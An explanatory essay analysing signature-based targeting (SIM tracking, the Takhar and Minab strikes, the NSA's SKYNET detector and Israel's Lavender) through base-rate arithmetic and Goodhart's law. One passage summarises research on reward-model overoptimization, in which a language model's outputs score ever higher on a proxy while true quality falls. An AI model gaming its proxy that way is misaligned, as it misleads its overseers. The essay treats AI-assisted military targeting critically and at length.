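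A reading often has several steps of its own. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows an invented strike in which a SIM card enters a community centre that an army is watching. Software intercepts a text message and translates part of it as "launching soon". Telecoms records show that the card belongs to a man called Christo, and a scoring system gives him seven out of ten, the cut-off for classing someone as a member of the enemy army. Even if five such steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time.

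The decision rule fails when it accepts evidence that doesn't establish who the target is. Jeremy Scahill, a journalist who investigated American phone tracking, told Democracy Now! in 2014 that the rules required two sources of intelligence before a strike, and that a phone signal and an overhead image could satisfy this requirement. Suppose the signal places a suspect's phone in a car and the image shows a man in the car. Both could be accurate even if the man were the suspect's cousin, who had borrowed the phone. A White House spokeswoman responded that the government did not select targets based on only one source, which is consistent with Scahill's account.

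Of these failures, only a misreading violates the written criteria. The criteria consist of a definition, a signature and a rule, so if one of those is wrong, a strike can comply with all of them and still kill a civilian. An investigator can discover that a crew mistook a pipe for a rifle by comparing the strike with the criteria, but needs another source of information about who the dead were to find out that rifles were the wrong thing to look for.

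### How many of the people flagged are fighters

Even with the right definition and flawless sensors, a signature that looks fairly discriminating can pick out mostly civilians. How many depends on three quantities: the share of fighters in the population (*b*, often called the base rate), the share of fighters who show the signature (*h*, which is one minus the miss rate), and the false alarm rate (*f*). Then

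precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The top of the fraction is the fighters flagged, as a share of the population, and the bottom is everyone flagged.

In a hypothetical valley of 10,000 men, 100 are fighters. Sixty of the fighters and 3 per cent of the civilians show the signature.

| | Show the signature | Do not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Civilians | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
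| All men | 357 | 9,643 | 10,000 |

The attacker flags 357 men, of whom 60, or 17 per cent, are fighters. Most are not fighters because the false alarm rate of 3 per cent applies to 9,900 people, while the hit rate of 60 per cent applies to only 100.

Odds make it easier to see how much better a signature would need to be. The odds that a man picked at random from the valley is a fighter are 1 to 99. The signature is 20 times as common among fighters as among civilians (60 per cent against 3), so the odds for a man who shows it are 20 to 99. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as sparing a fighter, Seth Lazar's calculation requires odds of at least 10 to 1. The signature would then have to be at least 990 times as common among fighters as among civilians. If it still caught 60 fighters, no more than six of the 9,900 civilians could share it.

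Better equipment does little to close that gap. If the sensor also wrongly reports the signature in 1 per cent of the men who lack it, those errors add about 96 civilians and lower precision to 13 per cent. A perfect sensor would only bring precision back to 17 per cent. A signature that matched every fighter in the valley would raise it to 25 per cent, because 297 civilians would still match it too.

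Changing where the attacker looks makes much more difference. If half the men at a remote training camp are fighters, the same signature with the same error rates will be right about roughly 95 per cent of the men it flags. Probably the best statistical defence of signature strikes is that analysts start from a compound or convoy they already suspect, rather than scanning whole valleys. This defence works if the earlier suspicion is well founded and doesn't rest on the same traits as the signature. For example, an analyst who suspects a compound because armed men visit it, and then flags its visitors for being armed, is counting the same evidence twice.

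Precision can also fall over time without anyone making a mistake or changing their behaviour. If the campaign succeeds in halving the number of fighters in the valley to 50, 30 of them show the signature, alongside the same 297 civilians, and precision drops to 9 per cent.

Fighters who learn the signature have good reason to stop showing it. Suppose that only 10 of the original 100 still do. The attacker now flags 307 men, of whom 10, or about 3 per cent, are fighters. The false alarm rate among civilians is still exactly 3 per cent, because they don't know about the signature and haven't changed their behaviour. A command that tested its detector only on civilians would therefore miss the decline. To detect it, the command would have to test a fresh sample of fighters, who are the people it has most trouble finding.

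### How a proxy breaks under pressure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, of which only the last needs an opponent. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four.

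Regressional Goodhart follows from any imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be less outstanding as players than they are tall. In targeting, if an analyst ranked people by how often they call numbers on a kill list, the top of the ranking would include militants, but also people who simply make a lot of calls. According to Gareth Porter, a journalist quoted by Geographical Imaginations, network analysis in Afghanistan counted calls and visits without distinguishing between kinds of relationship. He says civilians' phones therefore kept turning up on charts of insurgent networks, and anyone whose phone had several links to listed numbers was likely to be added to the list.

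How serious this problem is depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, as human height roughly does, they find only a weak effect. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not very rare, they find that *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*, which means that beyond some point a higher score is a sign of a worse candidate.

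Call counts plausibly have such a tail, because a taxi dispatcher can make a hundred times as many calls as his neighbour. The theory fits targeting only loosely, since *G* varies by degrees and a person either is a lawful target or isn't. The discrepancy is also unlikely to be independent of the goal, because the most important commanders have the most reason to stay off the phone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the two are not independent.

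In extremal Goodhart, a proxy works over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes, where conditions are different. Analysts who learn that six armed men travelling together are more suspicious than two, and ten more suspicious than six, might wrongly conclude that forty are more suspicious still. Forty armed men sitting in the open are quite likely to be at a wedding, a funeral or a jirga, because fighters who fear drones avoid gathering in such numbers.

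*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a similar reversal in machine learning. A "gold" model stood in for human judges, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate its ratings. When the researchers optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, the gold rating rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's rating kept climbing as if the answers were still improving.

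Causal Goodhart arises when two things are correlated but neither causes the other. The same work on language models gives answer length as a possible case. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces long answers that are no better. In a military version, analysts might find that districts with a lot of motorcycle traffic at night also have a lot of roadside bombs. If both are high because the police left, attacking motorcyclists will reduce the traffic but not the bombing. The attacks will also kill people who were only riding home, and the fall in traffic may look like progress.

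A related problem arises when someone builds a detector from labeled past examples, because the labels may themselves be proxies. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, and its designers had trained it to predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending well, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

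There is no verified set of fighters on which to train a detector, only people whom some agency has judged to be militants. If that agency labels unidentified people killed in its strikes "other militants", as the CIA did in the assessments NBC saw, a detector trained on its files would learn to reproduce its judgments, including the mistakes. The detector could also pass its tests easily, because the test cases would carry the same labels.

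### Phones that change hands

Adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent who games the proxy. A fighter can get rid of the signature, as in the invented valley, or pass it to someone else, which is more dangerous for bystanders. Fighters have done both with SIM cards.

In February 2014 The Intercept, a news site, published an investigation by Scahill and Glenn Greenwald into how the US National Security Agency (NSA) located people for drone strikes. Their main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, whose account was supported by secret documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. A device on the drone imitated a mobile phone mast and forced the target's phone or SIM card to connect to it, which revealed the phone's position to within about 30 feet. According to emptywheel's *Death by Geolocation* (2014), the operator estimated that phone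 tracking was used in the overwhelming majority of the high-value target operations he worked on in Afghanistan.

The operator said that the technology had "absolutely" killed innocent people. He also insisted that it had eliminated terrorists and networks of bomb-makers, which makes his account of its failures more credible, though it is still the account of one unnamed man.

Some targets knew they were being tracked through their phones. Some had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their identity in the targeting system. Taliban leaders would mix up their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and leave with different ones. Other targets didn't know their phones were being tracked, and lent them to friends, spouses or children with the SIM card still inside. The method also fails if the target switches the phone off, as Schneier on Security's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's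 Physical Location* points out.

Lending phones innocently may have endangered more bystanders than swapping SIM cards to evade tracking. When commanders swap cards in a bag, the attacker loses track of which commander is which, but whoever leaves with a listed card is probably still a fighter. When a man lends his phone to his son, a civilian ends up carrying the listed card. In both cases, the drone's equipment locates the listed card correctly.

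### The Takhar strike

The 2010 air strike in Takhar that killed the election agent Zabet Amanullah went wrong in a similar way, except that the SIM card had never belonged to the intended target. Kate Clark reconstructed the intelligence behind the strike in *The Takhar attack* (2011), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation. She had unusually good access, drawing on survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit that carried out the attack.

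The trail started with a detainee in American custody. Extracts from her report in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) describe what happened next. The detainee's information led the unit to a relative of his, Muhammad Amin, the Taliban official whom the military later claimed to have killed. Analysts then monitored mobile phones to map a cluster of people connected with the Taliban and with the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, another militant group. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that he had taken over its SIM card and was now calling himself Zabet Amanullah.

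Amanullah was in fact using his own phone and name. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He had worked in human rights and had survived three periods of imprisonment and torture. Local media had covered him during the election campaign, and people in the presidential palace knew him well. The unit never looked into his background. Amin later told another researcher that he and Amanullah had discussed the election by phone about two days before the attack.

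Two aircraft bombed the campaign convoy repeatedly, and two attack helicopters then received permission to fire on the survivors. The phone mix-up does not fully explain the ten deaths, because the unit had also assumed that everyone travelling with Amanullah was one of his fighters. Clark asked whether American military lawyers really accepted that being close to a listed target made a civilian a presumed combatant. She also asked whether the military had quietly made it harder for a wounded or helpless target to count as out of the fight.

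The special forces officers told Clark that the technical evidence for Amin and Amanullah being one person was irrefutable. That seems wrong, since Amin was alive after the strike and gave an interview in Pakistan. The officers may have been confident because their evidence was about the phone. Its SIM card was in the convoy, and the phone had been in contact with Amin's. Watching the phone for longer would have confirmed both facts, but checking the newspapers or calling Kabul would have revealed the error. Clark blamed the reliance on signals intelligence with almost no human sources.

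The definition of a target fit Amin, at least if he had the fighting role the unit believed he had, and the sensors worked. The chain failed because the unit used a SIM card as a proxy for a man and because a rule made his companions targets too.

### An out-of-date record at Minab

A proxy can also fail because circumstances change and nobody updates the record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The target was a building, so this was not a signature strike, but it seems to have resulted from a similar substitution, in which the attackers relied on what the building had once been.

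The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show the building inside the base's guarded perimeter in October 2013. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, three gates had been added, and two guard posts were gone. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

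Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had reportedly drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database.

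The military also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. These lists are proxies too, since an officer may take a building's absence from them as a sign that it isn't protected. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that his colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Pete Hegseth had stopped efforts to update it.

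Artificial intelligence may have played a part in the strike on the Iranian school. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which has Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the military's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. These reports do not establish that software proposed the school as a target.

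The Pentagon has not publicly answered these questions. Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg's reporting that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November.

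It is therefore still unclear whether the strike met its own criteria. If the target developers had an official record of a naval facility and nothing to contradict it, the building probably passed every check they were supposed to make. But three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the military ignored a safeguard against this kind of mistake.

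## SKYNET, the NSA's courier detector

Agencies seldom reveal how they build a signature, and almost never reveal how well it works. One exception is a slide deck from June 2012 in which NSA analysts explained how they had built a signature from phone records and tested it. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

The analysts were looking for al-Qaeda's couriers, who carried messages for its senior leaders. A single courier could be extremely valuable, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place the year before by tracking one through his calling patterns. The NSA called its programme SKYNET, the name of the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

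The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) asks whether analysts can start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find other phones that behave similarly. The analysts scanned all of the about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, instead of following chains of calls from known suspects. A man could therefore attract attention without ever having spoken to a suspect.

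### From phone records to a score

The analysts reduced each phone's records to 80 features, which measured its user's routines, contacts and travel. One was the average number of incoming calls per day. Another was the number of different cells (the areas that phone masts cover) in which the phone had appeared, which was higher for the couriers' phones than for a typical Pakistani's.

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a second presentation that describes the suspicious behaviour in more detail. Analysts searched bulk call records from Pakistan's main phone companies for people who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month. They also looked for phones that only received calls, often went dead, or kept changing SIM card or handset. A careful courier might do all of these things, but so might a trader with customers in Lahore, an old handset and no phone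 credit.

For the first detector, the analysts averaged the known couriers' features to get a point called the centroid, then scored every other phone by how close its features were to that point. This works badly if couriers differ from one another. If one travels every week and rarely calls anyone, while another travels monthly and calls constantly, their average describes neither of them.

The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone appeared in more than 40 cells last month and, if so, whether it received more calls than it made. The computer picks the questions that best separate the couriers in the training data from everyone else. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of phones, and each question is chosen using only some of the features,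 so the trees tend to make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a more ordinary use of the method. To find secret surveillance aircraft, BuzzFeed News trained a random forest on almost 100 known FBI and Department of Homeland Security planes and 500 random ones. The NSA had 100,000 random phones but only seven that it knew belonged to couriers.

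### The test on seven phones

Testing a detector on the same data it was trained on makes it look better than it is, so the analysts held out one courier's phone at a time, trained the detector on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the one held out. They compared these scores with those of 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, all of which they assumed to be innocent.

That assumption probably did little harm. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* is right in principle to object that any couriers in the random group would have trained the algorithm to ignore people like them. But if the 55 million selectors included 1,000 couriers' phones, a random 100,000 would contain about two, too few wrong labels to change much.

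For the main results, the analysts set the cut-off score so that the detector missed half the couriers, then counted the random phones that scored above it. The last column below shows how many false alarms each rate would produce across all 55 million selectors.

| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Out of 100,000 phones | Out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, outgoing features only | 43% | 43,000 | 23.7 million |
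| Centroid, all features | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training numbers | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Guessing at random would give a false alarm rate of 50 per cent, so the centroid was not much use. It had done better in earlier experiments, but its performance fell when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. A false alarm rate therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the detector.

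The random forest was far better, but seven phones are too few to show how much better. The cut-off for a 50 per cent miss rate depends on the score of one phone, the one that ranked fourth. If a cut-off catches four of the seven couriers, it could plausibly catch anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent of all couriers (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Even that range assumes that the seven were typical. The NSA knew about them because something had given them away, and couriers who escaped notice may well have used their phones differently.

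Each of the seven was also a phone number paired with a SIM card, so they may not have been seven different men. If two pairs belonged to the same courier, holding out one would have left the other in the training data, making the test easier than it looked.

### The extra numbers

To get more examples, the analysts searched Anchory, an NSA archive of intelligence reports, for the word "courier" and extracted the phone numbers from the matching reports. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. When they trained the forest on these numbers as well as the known couriers', the false alarm rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent.

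The analysts seem to have kept testing the detector on the original seven phones after training it on the new examples. If so, the improvement was real, at least for those seven, and would mean that the couriers travelled much like other people whose travel interested the NSA. Testing on the new examples would have shown only that the detector could recognise the kind of people it was trained on, because the analysts chose those examples partly for their travel, which is also one of the main things the detector measures.

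This defence fails if any of the seven phones were among the new numbers. Reports about couriers are an obvious place to find known couriers' phones, and the NSA does not mention having removed them. If they stayed in, the detector had been trained on some of the phones it was supposed to find.

The extra numbers also meant that the detector was partly learning to predict whose number ends up in an NSA report, much as the hospital software learned to predict spending instead of need. A number might appear in a report about a courier because it belonged to him, to his brother or to a journalist who received a tape from him. The travel filter would keep the number of any of them who traveled in a way an analyst found interesting.

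By another measure, the extra numbers made the detector slightly worse. The analysts scored each courier's phone by its place in the ranking, giving 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth and so on, and then averaged the scores. With the extra numbers, the average fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. In their conclusions, the analysts put the improved false alarm rate next to an average of about 1/10, apparently from the earlier version.

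These averages also show that some random phone outranked the courier every time. If any of the seven couriers' phones had come first in its ranking, the average would have been at least 1/7, and it was lower in both versions. This contradicts a common account of the test, including CorpWatch's, which describes the agency as ecstatic that the software had identified the seventh courier.

### How many flagged phones would be couriers'

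*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) observes that a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but that finding terrorists is a completely different problem. One difference is that couriers are a minute share of all phone users, whereas junk is a large share of all email.

Suppose 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. With a 50 per cent miss rate, the detector would flag 500 of them. At the lower false alarm rate, it would also flag 4,400 other phones, so by the precision formula from the last section, about 10 per cent of the flagged phones would be couriers'. At the higher rate, it would flag 99,000 others, and precision would be about 0.5 per cent.

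| Couriers' phones among 55 million | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, and the agency probably didn't know either. But 1,000 seems high for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so the real precision may have been closer to 1 per cent than 10 per cent.

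The test is also too small to show whether the detector's error rate is low enough for a strike. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as sparing a fighter, Seth Lazar's calculation allows at most one false alarm for every ten couriers caught. If the detector caught 500 couriers' phones, the limit would be 50 false alarms among 55 million phones, or roughly one per million. A sample of 100,000 phones would usually contain no false alarms, even if the detector's rate were several times that limit. The figure of 0.008 per cent is itself rough because it corresponds to only eight phones. Allowing for chance alone, the number flagged nationwide could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700.

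The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few people in a large population. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's screening of air passengers would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9 per cent accurate.

News reports often converted the NSA's higher error rate into a number of victims. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the rate could mean that about 99,000 people were mislabelled. That figure is extrapolated from a test, and there is no evidence that the NSA ever drew up a list that long. The figure also counts selectors, and some people have several.

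### Agreement with earlier suspicion

After the test, the analysts ran the detector on all 55 million selectors and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. Of these, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had singled them out for surveillance. Without the extra training numbers, the top 500 had included five. A random 500 would have contained 0.64 on average, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

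The detector was clearly responding to something that also interested the NSA's other analysts. But the NSA can task a selector for many reasons, and the count treated any tasked selector as a success, whether or not it belonged to a courier. The random average implies that the agency had tasked about 70,000 selectors in Pakistan, far more than any plausible number of couriers. The Intercept reports that the legible part of the list included people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

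Reuse of training data could also explain the jump from five to 21, which would make the result less impressive. The analysts had just trained the detector on a batch of numbers that appeared in intelligence reports, and such numbers are likely to be tasked. Unless the analysts removed them before scanning the country, the detector would have given some of its top scores to phones used to train it.

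Even if all 21 had been couriers, that would leave 479 phones whose users the NSA had not tasked. The analysts reported that many untasked selectors had "interesting travel patterns", but the detector had flagged them for much the same reason. Finding out what share were really couriers would have required investigating a random sample of the high scorers by other means, such as human sources.

The FBI did something similar with an earlier NSA programme, Stellar Wind, which searched American communications records for numbers at the centre of possible terrorist networks. According to CorpWatch, the numbers often belonged to takeaway restaurants, and agents began calling the tips "Pizza Hut cases". Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, estimated that 99 per cent of the tips led nowhere. The agents could check a tip by visiting the address, which would have been much harder in Waziristan.

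### Ahmad Zaidan

To show what the detector could do, the analysts gave a slide to its highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The phone, they thought, probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The slide showed his photograph and his number on a terrorism watch list, and labelled him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. It also recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera. (Some later accounts give him the highest score in the country, but the NSA's claim covered only phones that had visited those two cities.)

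Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times, reported on the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received tapes of bin Laden's messages for broadcast. A reporter with such sources travels to where militants are and gets calls from them, so Zaidan's phone may have matched the signature. The Committee to Protect Journalists said in 2015 that the NSA's information appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources.

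He "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said a journalist's job was to reach out to everybody, and that he had published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad. He was also afraid, saying, "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." In an article for Al Jazeera's website, which CorpWatch quotes, he asked whether he was supposed to have only the phone numbers of garbage collectors. He added that the NSA had ignored years of his television reports, which showed where he had been and whom he had met. He also said that al-Qaeda and the Brotherhood were enemies.

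The evidence mostly supports Zaidan on al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, who had also interviewed bin Laden, had known Zaidan for more than a decade and called him a first-class journalist. Letters from bin Laden's house are stronger evidence because they weren't written to clear Zaidan's name. In one from 2010, bin Laden treats him as a reporter rather than a subordinate, telling his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary but not to get involved in how he makes it. The Brotherhood label may have had some basis. Jordan Daily reported that when Syria's new government made Zaidan a media adviser in August 2025, analysts saw a possible opening to the Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. But past membership would not make him an al-Qaeda courier or a lawful target.

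Zaidan was on the watch list before the detector flagged him, so the analysts could treat his high score as confirmation. But if he was first suspected because of his contacts with militants, which seems likely, the score added little, because the watch list and the detector would both have reflected his reporting on al-Qaeda.

Zaidan's case also shows a weakness in the average false alarm rate. SKYNET may flag eight phones in 100,000 overall, but the risk is much higher for a Pakistani journalist who covers militants, and a random sample of 100,000 contains few such people. More data would not help them. Another month of records would probably clear someone flagged by a chance error, but Zaidan would have kept matching for as long as he did his job.

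His phone may still have been useful to the NSA, because a man who met al-Qaeda's leaders might lead the agency to them. Bin Laden worried in another letter that the Americans could be tracking the journalist. This doesn't settle whether it is right to spy on a journalist for that purpose.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

SKYNET drew wide attention in February 2016, when the news site Ars Technica published an article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup suggesting that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which produces statistics on human rights abuses. He said that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test its model. If the agency had used the same records for both, he said, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit". Researchers usually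 hold some data back from training to use for testing, and he thought that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" without that step.

The NSA held data back, at least for the couriers, by testing each of their seven phones on a detector trained without that phone. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes this procedure a paragraph after quoting Ball's objection, while Nextgov reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data. Ball's objection was conditional, and the condition seems to be false for the seven couriers.

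The NSA used 100,000 random phones for training and 100,000 for testing, but the slides do not show whether they were the same phones. A random forest can come close to memorising its training data, so it would seldom flag a phone that had been labelled innocent in training. If the two groups were the same, the real false alarm rate could be much higher than 0.008 per cent.

Ball made a narrower criticism to SC Magazine, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The slides support these points well. Seven phones are too few, the NSA's known couriers may not resemble unknown ones, and agreement with the tasking list is a poor substitute for finding out who people are. He also told Ars Technica that the work was "bad science". That seems a little harsh for a first experiment whose authors called their results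 preliminary and said that much remained to be done, though it would be fair if anyone had used the scores to decide whom to kill.

### From scores to strikes

Often, the claim that someone did so rests on a remark by Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA. In April 2014, he debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content." Hayden agreed and added, "We kill people based on metadata."

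People who quote Hayden usually leave out his next sentence. ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reports that he then said the government did not do this with "this metadata", apparently meaning the phone records it collected from Americans. He was therefore admitting that metadata play a part in some killings abroad. He did not mention SKYNET, and he may have meant only locating a known man by his phone, as the drones in Afghanistan did.

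The slides do not connect the scores to strikes either. The second presentation lists the courier detector as one of several analytical tools, followed by a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports. Analysts would check whom the traveller met, whether he had a companion, and whether their phones were linked to other suspects. This intelligence work could lead to a strike, an arrest, more surveillance or nothing.

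Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats the suggestion that most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 may have been innocent. Some may well have been, but the courier detector can't explain most of the deaths, because most happened before June 2012, when it was still an experiment.

Critics of the Ars Technica article concentrated on how the NSA used the scores. Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether the scores were a basis for targeting decisions at all. Jim Treinen, a security researcher who spoke to SC Magazine, expected that human analysts made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also calls it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself, and more likely that metadata were one of several sources. A lawsuit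 by Zaidan failed partly because he could not link the SKYNET list to a kill list.

These replies are right about the evidence, but they don't show that the scores were harmless. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used them. Nobody outside the government knows whether the detector went into regular service, what cut-off score it used, whether analysts found out who the other 479 people were, or whether a high score ever helped to put anyone on a target list.

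Even an accurate courier detector would not settle whether the couriers it found were lawful targets. Al-Qaeda's couriers are lawful targets on the American view of membership, but under the ICRC's guidance the answer depends on what they carry, which phone records without content don't show. Taking orders for a particular attack to the men who will carry it out probably counts as direct participation in hostilities, while taking a tape to a television station does not.

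Just Security warns of a more gradual effect, in which associations and correlations replace the legal test of what a person has done. It notes that the United States put far more money and analysis into identifying targets than into identifying civilians. Civilians could do little to protect themselves, since nobody in Peshawar could know which combination of journeys and missed calls a random forest would classify as suspicious.

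The harm from a wrong score would depend on the other evidence about the man. A source who knew him could expose the mistake, but a phone signal and an overhead image, which Jeremy Scahill said could count as two sources, would add no reason to think he was a courier.

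## Lavender and the choice of a cut-off score

Nobody has shown that SKYNET's scores led to a strike, but unnamed Israeli intelligence officers say they used scores from a system called Lavender to choose targets for strikes in Gaza.

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on the accounts of six officers who had used artificial intelligence to find targets in the war that began when Hamas, the Islamist movement governing Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Guardian published a similar article the same day, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

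The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer cross-checked the evidence on each one. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of men. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the army didn't know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

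The army used Lavender to find them. The software learned the characteristics of known militants, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who shared them. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential target. Four of the officers said it marked some 37,000 people, which B. described as the peak length of the list. The officers did not say how many of these people the air force attacked, though B. spoke of thousands. By their account, about two weeks into the war the army let staff treat the list much like an order, with a human check that could take 20 seconds.

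### The army's account

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also told +972 that no such kill list existed and that an analyst had to examine each target independently.

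*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers, revived the argument in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduced the military's reply that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike" and that artificial intelligence had never independently selected a target. The military added that the interviewees mostly knew only the early, intelligence stages of a strike and were speculating about the rest. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, similarly argues that intelligence outputs were inputs to commanders' decisions.

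That objection is fair for some of what the soldiers say about how commanders approved strikes. It is much weaker against their account of Lavender, because the training data, scores and cut-off belong to the intelligence stage, where most of them worked. But *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is not wholly independent of the 2024 article, because the filmmakers say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports.

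The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Lavender could be a store of intelligence that automatically fills a category, such as suspected militants, according to its users' settings. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has played the system down as a glorified Excel sheet. But a spreadsheet would be enough to produce a target list if someone sorted it by score and chose a cut-off.

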